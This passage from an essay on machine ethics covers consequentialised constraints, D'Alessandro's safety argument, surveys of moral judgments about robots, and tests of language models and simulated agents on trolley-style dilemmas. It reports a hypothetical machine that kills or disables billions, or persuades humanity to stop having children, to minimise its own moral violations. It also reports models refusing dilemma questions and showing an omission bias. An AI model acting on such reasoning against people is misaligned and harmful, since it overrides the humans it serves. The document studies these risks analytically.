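In 1993, James Dreier proposed taking whatever is relevant about an act under another moral theory and building it into the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, then the fact that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence. Andrew Oldenquist had earlier argued that lying is an effect of speaking in a certain way, which stretches the ordinary idea of an effect. Later writers say instead that an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if the agent performed it, such as the fact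 that the agent has lied.

HERA can accommodate this because its consequences are facts that hold under an option. A modeller can turn the penalty V into a utility by adding the fact "the agent has pushed someone to his death" with a utility of −100. Pushing the man then totals 4 − 100 = −96 and refraining totals −4, so the ordinary utilitarian formula forbids the push.

To reproduce an absolute ban, the modeller has to give any violation a utility of negative infinity. An option that involves one killing then has the same total utility as an option that involves a thousand. Under uncertainty, any act with a nonzero chance of violating the ban also has an expected utility of negative infinity. Building the ban into the utility function therefore leads to the same difficulties as using a filter.

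A constraint also forbids an agent from committing one violation to prevent several by other agents. If every killing had a utility of −100 whoever committed it, the robot would again have to kill the sixth person to save the hostages. Each agent's ranking of outcomes, including the robot's, must therefore give special weight to that agent's own killings, so there is no longer one ranking that everybody should follow. Consequentialisers say that an outcome is good relative to an agent, which does not mean that it benefits the agent.

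Parfit showed that agents with separate rankings of this kind can do badly even by their own standards. Suppose two delivery robots have each made three promises. If one robot breaks its first promise, the other has time to keep its second and third. If it keeps its first promise, the other has to break both of those. The table gives the number of promises each robot breaks.

| | Second robot keeps its first promise | Second robot breaks its first promise |
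|---|---|---|
| First robot keeps its first promise | 2 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| First robot breaks its first promise | 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Each robot breaks one promise fewer by keeping its first promise, whatever the other does. But if both keep their first promise, each breaks two promises, whereas each would have broken only one if both had broken their first. Under a shared ranking that counted every broken promise equally, both robots should break their first promise, because the total would fall from four to two. But robots with that ranking would no longer have the constraint, since each would break a promise whenever this allowed others to keep two.

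The rewriting also loses the deontologist's explanation. She thinks the robot must not push the man because of what pushing would do to him, and the ranking replaces this reason with a low score for an outcome, from the robot's point of view. That loss may not matter to a programmer who only needs the right verdicts, but it matters to anyone who wants utility to measure welfare, because the −100 for pushing is not a loss of anybody's welfare. If every theory can be written as maximising something, we learn nothing about how a machine will treat people from the fact that it maximises until we know how it ranks outcomes.

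### Whether constraints make a machine safe

D’Alessandro argues that a machine governed by a standard form of deontology need not be especially safe, although many people expect firm rules against harming to make a machine safer than one that maximises utility. He agrees that a utilitarian machine would take dangerous actions if they had the highest expected utility. He calls a machine safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and he concentrates on extreme cases such as human extinction.

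His main argument starts from the moderate view that harms count for much more than benefits. Suppose a typical life contains 80 units of good and 20 of bad, and that causing harm counts ten times as much as causing benefit. Creating that life then scores 80 − 10 × 20 = −120, even though the person who lives it is glad to be alive. On this view, having children would be wrong, and it would be better if humanity died out. David Benatar has defended a similar conclusion, partly because he thinks most lives are very bad, but with the multiplier it follows for fairly good lives too.

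Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extended this reasoning to almost everything we do. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people meet and conceive children, so the drive helps cause all the harms in those children's lives. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, and benefits can't easily make up for the harm an agent causes, the agent should do as little as possible.

A machine that accepted such conclusions might switch itself off, but D'Alessandro describes more harmful responses. Suppose the machine expects people to use it to settle other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds, and regards doing so as an enormous wrong. If it aims to minimise its own future violations, it might disable or kill ten billion people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ later. If it may not commit any violation in the process, it could still try to persuade humanity to stop having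 children, and a very persuasive machine might succeed.

He finds similar dangers in other forms of deontology. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose serious harm without consent can object to procreation, since nobody consents to being born. A machine that followed Taurek in refusing to add up losses would have no special reason to prevent the largest disasters. One suggested compromise is a weighted lottery, in which each option's chance is proportional to the number of people it saves. If the choice were between the death of everyone and the death of half the population, the lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

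The most violent of these scenarios depends on treating violations of constraints as something to minimise. A machine that kills ten billion people to reduce its later violations is applying a utilitarianism of rights to its own actions over time. Nozick's constraint, understood as a limit on what the machine may do now, would forbid the killing whatever the machine expected to do later. D'Alessandro is right that some philosophers defend the minimising version, so a designer can't assume that a machine with "deontological" values will follow Nozick's.

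The argument that ordinary action is wrong is also disputable, as D'Alessandro accepts. He endorses a reply by Charlotte Unruh, who holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when an act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm. Driving to the shops changes who will exist, but it doesn't normally raise anyone's risk of harm. He worries that a machine might miss such a reply or reject it. People who derive a monstrous conclusion from their favourite theory usually take it as evidence against the theory, and we can't rely on a machine to do the same.

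Designers could weaken the multiplier. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, creating the typical life would score 80 − 2 × 20 = 40 and be permissible. D'Alessandro replies that the closer the multiplier gets to 1, the closer the theory comes to consequentialism. Designers could also add absolute safety rules on top of the moral theory, but those rules would need to handle small risks and choices in which every option is dangerous.

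D'Alessandro's argument supports his modest conclusion that rules against harm do not guarantee safety. He does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or claim that a utilitarian machine would be safer. A machine bound by a constraint like HERA's do-no-harm is more likely to fail by doing too little. In the burning-house case, a robot that could get everyone out only by breaking one person's wrist would have to leave them all inside.

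## What experiments show about people and machines

Psychologists have often asked whether a machine should harm one person, usually by killing them, to save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's judgments of humans and robots. In its scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them all. An agent at the switch can divert the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. The agent is a repairman in one version and a repair robot in the other.

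The 316 participants in the two online experiments expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to, and blamed it more if it didn't. They generally thought it permissible for the repairman to divert the train too, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. People seemed to want machines to follow the utilitarian principle more closely than they demand of one another.

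Other versions of the experiment complicated this result. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the case so that the agent uses the one person as a means of saving the four. Participants judged the killing to be worse than inaction whether a human or a robot did it, which roughly matches the principle of double effect. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) found in three studies of a national-security dilemma that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blamed them to different degrees. People's answers may also depend on what kind of machine they imagine. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) found that people judge a machine more as they would a human if they think it can plan and act for itself.

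People can approve of a machine's choice without wanting machines to make such choices. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, in part because they think machines lack a complete mind.

### The repairman, the robot and its engineers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, repeated the mine-train case with 1,002 adults in the United States and added the people who build the robot. Each participant read one of four versions. In the first three, participants said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. In the last, they said how the engineers may and should program the robot.

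| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Agent should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

These results do not support the 2015 finding that people expect more utilitarian choices from robots. The same share of participants thought it permissible for the repairman and for the robot to divert the train. The share who thought the agent should divert it was 5.6 points higher for the robot, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.143). With about 250 people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is roughly 7.5 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 13 points.

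Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, and the older difference may still hold there. They cite thirteen studies that Malle's group published in 2025, in which people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed humans less than robots for choosing inaction. They also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on allocating scarce resources, in which people wanted AI systems to be less utilitarian than humans, more often preferring that the AI systems put fairness before total welfare.

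Mentioning the engineers made a larger difference. The share of people who thought the programmed robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower than for the robot described on its own, and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower. Compared with the repairman, the drops were only 4.8 and 7.8 points, and neither is statistically significant. When people were asked whether diverting the train was permissible, the drops from the repairman were 9.3 and 8.2 points, which is borderline significant. The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human at the switch is therefore fairly weak.

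Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or leaving such a decision to a machine at all. A utilitarian could share the first worry, because a program will still follow the rule when its sensors miscount the people on the train. Even so, in every version, more than six in ten participants approved of diverting the train.

Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 also said that the agent should do it. Someone applying the utilitarian principle could not give both answers, because the principle permits every option it requires. Chen and Xie's explanation is that the duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it.

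Participants in other studies considered more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on rescues in which the agent must act. In the first, people judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. If all three lives have the same utility, the utilitarian principle requires saving the two. The participants seem to have considered what the victims deserved, as some people in the kidney study may have done.

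### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people about a machine that might sacrifice them, whereas the mine-train experiments never put participants on the train. In the first study, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But although respondents praised self-sacrificing cars and welcomed them on the road, they did not want to buy one for themselves.

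A law could require every car to minimise deaths. Respondents were more willing for the law to require the sacrifices this involves from algorithms than from human drivers. However, *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) reports that they did not approve of laws requiring self-sacrifice and would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such laws.

A utilitarian legislator has to include that reluctance in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law would save 10 lives a year in crashes but lead to 50 deaths by keeping people in ordinary, more dangerous cars. A utilitarian legislator should then reject the law, even though each car that protects its passenger by sacrificing ten pedestrians produces the worse result. In this case, the best rule for a single machine differs from the best rule for the people who regulate it.

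Surveys therefore give a utilitarian evidence about what people will accept and how they will react, but they do not show that the utilitarian principle is correct. A majority can be wrong, and people can approve of a verdict for reasons unrelated to total welfare. The mine train case is a particularly poor test of the principle because the doctrine of double effect also permits diverting the train.

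Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, raise a further problem for designers who want to give a robot the moral views people express in surveys. Survey dilemmas usually leave out uncertainty and limited computing time. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of people may need. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so it saves the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. Szabo and Modgil think such a robot should give less weight to utilitarian verdicts when it can't predict consequences well, even if most people prefer utilitarianism.

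Expected utility already accounts for some of this uncertainty. If the insulin would save 20 people, but only if the blockade lasts, saving it has the higher expected utility only when the chance of a lasting blockade is above 1 in 20. The robot goes wrong because its estimate of that chance is unreliable. A utilitarian would rather correct the estimate, for instance by checking how often the robot's past forecasts failed, than give the whole theory less weight. But a robot in a burning corridor may not have time for that, and would then need a rule of thumb.

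### How wording changes a language model's answer

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl put the same dilemmas to language models and reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not. They wondered whether more capable reasoning would make models more utilitarian in general.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested this with four OpenAI models and several wordings. The original version assumed familiarity with the trolley problem and used the question "Should I pull the lever?" One new version described the case in full, and another used a question about whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. A fourth only reversed the order of "Yes or No". Himmelreich ran each version 100 times on each model, and did the same for the footbridge case. The table gives the percentage of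 answers in favour of sacrificing the one person. The reasoning models are o3-mini and o3.

| Case and wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Trolley, described in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Trolley, "permissible" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Footbridge, original | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Footbridge, described in full | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
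| Footbridge, "permissible" | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

GPT-4o's support for pulling the lever rose from 14 to 100 per cent when it was asked a different question about the same case. Most of its other answers to the original question were refusals or gave no clear verdict, so the low figure did not reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. The trolley results are therefore not evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models did support pushing more often when the question described the scene, but they frequently refused to answer the original question.

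A model can support pulling the lever without following the utilitarian principle. When the case was described in full, GPT-4o always endorsed pulling the lever and never endorsed pushing the man. These verdicts fit the doctrine of double effect but not the utilitarian principle, which permits both acts.

Some of the answers may also not reflect a stable view. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "Yes" to the trolley question even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". The share of GPT-4o's answers to the original question that favoured pulling the lever fell from 30 per cent on 5 March 2026 to 14 per cent nine days later, although the version of the model was the same. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones, but anyone who tests a newer model with a single question on a single day could also mistake an unstable answer for a stable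 view.

### Choosing inaction whatever the outcome

Another kind of rewording switches which outcome follows if the agent does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if the agent tells him to, and the question is whether to tell him. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the agent stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "No" to both questions lets the deer suffer in the first case and die quickly in the second.

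The utilitarian principle requires "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second if a quick death has the higher total utility, and the reverse if it has the lower. It permits "No" to both only if the totals are exactly equal. Lee and colleagues count two "No" answers as omission bias, a preference for inaction regardless of the result.

Researchers tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. The smaller of two Gemma models from Google answered "No" to both questions in 55 per cent of pairs, and the larger did so in 30 per cent. For two Llama models from Meta, the figures were 49 per cent for the smaller and 11 per cent for the larger. The larger model in each family was more consistent. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" to both questions in 45 per cent of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6 per cent, but it made the opposite mistake in 23 per cent of pairs, recommending action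 both times.

These rates would be lower on a broader selection of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose the 218 pairs because simulated followers of different moral theories had disagreed about them. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was about 30 per cent on these pairs but about 17 per cent on a random sample from all 657 valid pairs. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but sometimes also made them more likely to recommend acting in both versions. A designer who measured only omission bias could see an improvement and miss the new bias.

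### Models that discuss the case

Discussion among models can also shift their answers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. Each model did this alone, and then in groups of two or three copies of itself that exchanged arguments over six rounds.

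In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to his death to save five, group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as throwing a switch. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

Human groups show a similar shift. In a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people in groups became more sensitive to consequences, but their regard for norms did not weaken. The change varied between models. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a norm when doing so had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some acts that maximised welfare, but also to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes.

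"Utilitarian" is therefore a doubtful name for at least part of the shift. Someone who applies the utilitarian principle must be willing to harm one person for greater total welfare, but must also count strangers equally and reject harm that does no good. Keshmirian and colleagues tested willingness to harm separately from impartiality, but their impartiality results are hard to interpret because they report that the groups became more impartial overall, yet five of their six model-by-model estimates are negative. Still, the ratings show that testing a model alone can miss how several copies will answer together.

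None of these experiments shows that a model applies the utilitarian principle when it acts. The models only answered questions about cases in which the researchers had listed the options and the deaths. A model that controls a care robot would have to detect that a resident is in danger, identify the options and estimate their effects before it could compare totals. It might do none of this even if it always answers that the lever should be pulled. To find out whether an agent applies the principle, researchers have to give it a task and watch what it does.

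### Five agents in a simulated rescue

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) ran such a test with agents that do follow explicit rules. A user sends a rescue vehicle to John, one of five victims on a grid. Each victim can wait 45 time units for a pickup, and the vehicle holds two people at once. Some cells are hazardous, for instance because of fire, and entering them breaks a norm.

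Five agents use the same planning software but have different rules for departing from their task of reaching John. The amoral agent simply goes to John. The utilitarian agent may pick up someone else nearby if this raises its utility. The deontic agent goes to John and avoids hazards. A fourth agent combines the utilitarian and deontic rules. The dutiful agent does the same, but it makes at most one detour, and only if it can still reach John in time.

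The agents measure utility as

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps, once with hazards that slowed the vehicle and once with hazards that did not. The table covers the runs in which hazards did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | Helps other victims on the way | Avoids hazards | Rescued the assigned victim |
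|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | 63% |
| Deontic | no | yes | 81% |
| Utilitarian and deontic | yes | yes | 51% |
| Dutiful | only if John can still be saved | yes | 81% |

The utilitarian principle permits abandoning John if doing so saves more people. When hazards slowed the vehicle, the utilitarian agent rescued more people than the amoral one, although it completed the fewest assigned rescues of the five agents. But the dutiful agent rescued the most people, so it did better than the utilitarian agent even by the utilitarian standard. It also reached John about as often as the deontic agent.

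This happens because the utilitarian agent accepts a detour if the state just after the pickup has a higher utility than the present state. Suppose another victim, Sheila, is four cells away on clear ground. Picking her up adds 50 and the time taken subtracts 4, so U rises by 46 and the agent turns towards her. If John dies because of the delay, the agent doesn't count the loss of 100, since it comes after the pickup. The agent also doesn't check whether another plan would be even better, although the utilitarian principle requires this.

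This is close to the mistake of the smart home that evaluated its lights one step at a time. An agent that knew the whole map and compared complete plans using the same formula could never end with a lower total than the dutiful agent, because the dutiful agent's route would be among its options. It would leave John only when doing so gave a higher total. The simulation is evidence against short-sighted maximising and shows that a commitment to finish the task can make up for some of the short-sightedness.

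When hazards did not slow the vehicle, the amoral agent always saved John, while the deontic agent failed to save him on nearly one map in five. When hazards did slow the vehicle, the ban on hazards helped the deontic agent, which saved him on 81 per cent of maps compared with the amoral agent's 73 per cent.

### Training agents on ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn from reward, whereas programmers wrote the rescue agents' rules. The tests used 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can divert it so that it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it so that only he dies. The agent also has the ordinary task of reaching a green square.

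Rosen and colleagues rank the applicable norms and weight them so that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs perfect compliance with all the lower ones. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. The score for "minimise harm" is 1 minus one-fifth of the number of deaths, and the score for "no personal harm" is 0 for pushing and 1 otherwise. The overall scores follow from these definitions and depend heavily on which norm is ranked first.

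| Choice | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise harm" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If only deaths matter, the utilitarian principle requires the push. Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them, so we can infer very little from a score close to 1 about how many people survived.

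In the standard switch case, which Rosen and colleagues scored by harm alone, an agent trained only on the task reward got 0.037, while one that moved at random got 0.297. The task reward covered reaching the goal quickly and staying unharmed, but not saving anyone. Subtracting a moral cost from the reward raised the score to 0.935. Two methods that instead limited the moral cost scored 0.890 and 0.024.

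Subtracting a cost gave the best average score in every reported scenario. This resembles the difference between penalties and filters, but it doesn't show which is better in general, because someone had to choose how much weight to give the cost. High scores also don't always reflect good decisions, since the random agent scored 0.955 in one scenario that added the option of self-sacrifice and ranked avoiding personal harm first.

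The ranking that Rosen and colleagues call "Utility" also differs from the utilitarian principle. It puts harm to humans first, then animals, then robots, and the same weighting method gives these three norms weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. If at most five humans can come to harm, the penalty for harming one of them is 20,200/5 = 4,040, while the penalty for harming every animal in the scenario is 200. An agent with a perfect score would therefore let all the animals die to spare one person any harm that the program records, whereas a utilitarian would first ask how much welfare the person and the animals each stood to lose.
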